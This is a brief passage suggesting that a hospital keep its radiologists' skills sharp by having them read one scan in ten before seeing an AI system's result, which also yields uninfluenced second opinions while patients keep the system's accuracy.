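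A hospital that wanted to preserve its radiologists' skill could have them read one scan in ten before they see the system's answer. The hospital would also get second opinions that the system hadn't influenced. The system could still read those scans afterwards, so patients would still benefit from its accuracy.
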